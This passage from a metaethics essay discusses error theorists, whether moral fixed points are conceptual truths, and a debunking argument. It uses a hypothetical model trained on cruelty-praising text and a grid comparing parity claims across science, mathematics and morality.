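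His second objection concerns error theorists, philosophers who think that all moral claims are false. They deny that cruelty is wrong, yet they seem to understand the words as well as anybody. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, likewise argue that the proposal wrongly implies that error theorists have a defective grasp of moral concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau respond that conceptual truths can be hard to see. McKay replies that experts come to see the difficult conceptual truths, whereas error theorists are experts who reject claims that almost everyone else finds obvious.

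Suppose a model is trained on a corpus that consistently praises cruelty and calls kindness "wrong". If "cruelty is wrong" is a conceptual truth, the model has learned a different concept with the same name, rather than made a mistake about wrongness. We would still have to decide which of the two concepts should guide what we do, and we can't decide that by definition.

### The views combined

The grid below applies the same debunking argument in every cell. According to this argument, the facts of a subject had no influence on what people wrote about it, so a model trained on their text has no connection to those facts. The parity claim "holds" for a subject if the argument debunks both that subject and morality, or neither. The first row assumes that naturalists can solve the problem of reference, and the third assumes that people's writings reveal the attitudes that would survive reflection.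 The first two columns assume that Leng is wrong to tie the truths of arithmetic to truths about lions and pebbles. The last column concerns what the mathematical story contains, not whether numbers exist.

| | Platonism: one universe of sets | Pluralism: many universes | Fictionalism: no numbers or sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral facts are natural facts** | Holds for science. Fails for mathematics, which is easier to debunk than morality. | Holds for science and set theory. Fails for arithmetic, which is easier to debunk than morality. | Holds for science and mathematics. The argument debunks nothing. |
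| **Moral facts are non-natural and have no effects** | Holds for mathematics. Fails for science. | Holds for arithmetic. Fails for set theory and science. | Fails for science and mathematics. The argument debunks only morality. |
| **Moral facts depend on attitudes** | Holds for science. Fails for mathematics, which is easier to debunk than morality. | Holds for science and set theory. Fails for arithmetic, which is easier to debunk than morality. | Holds for science and mathematics. The argument debunks nothing. |
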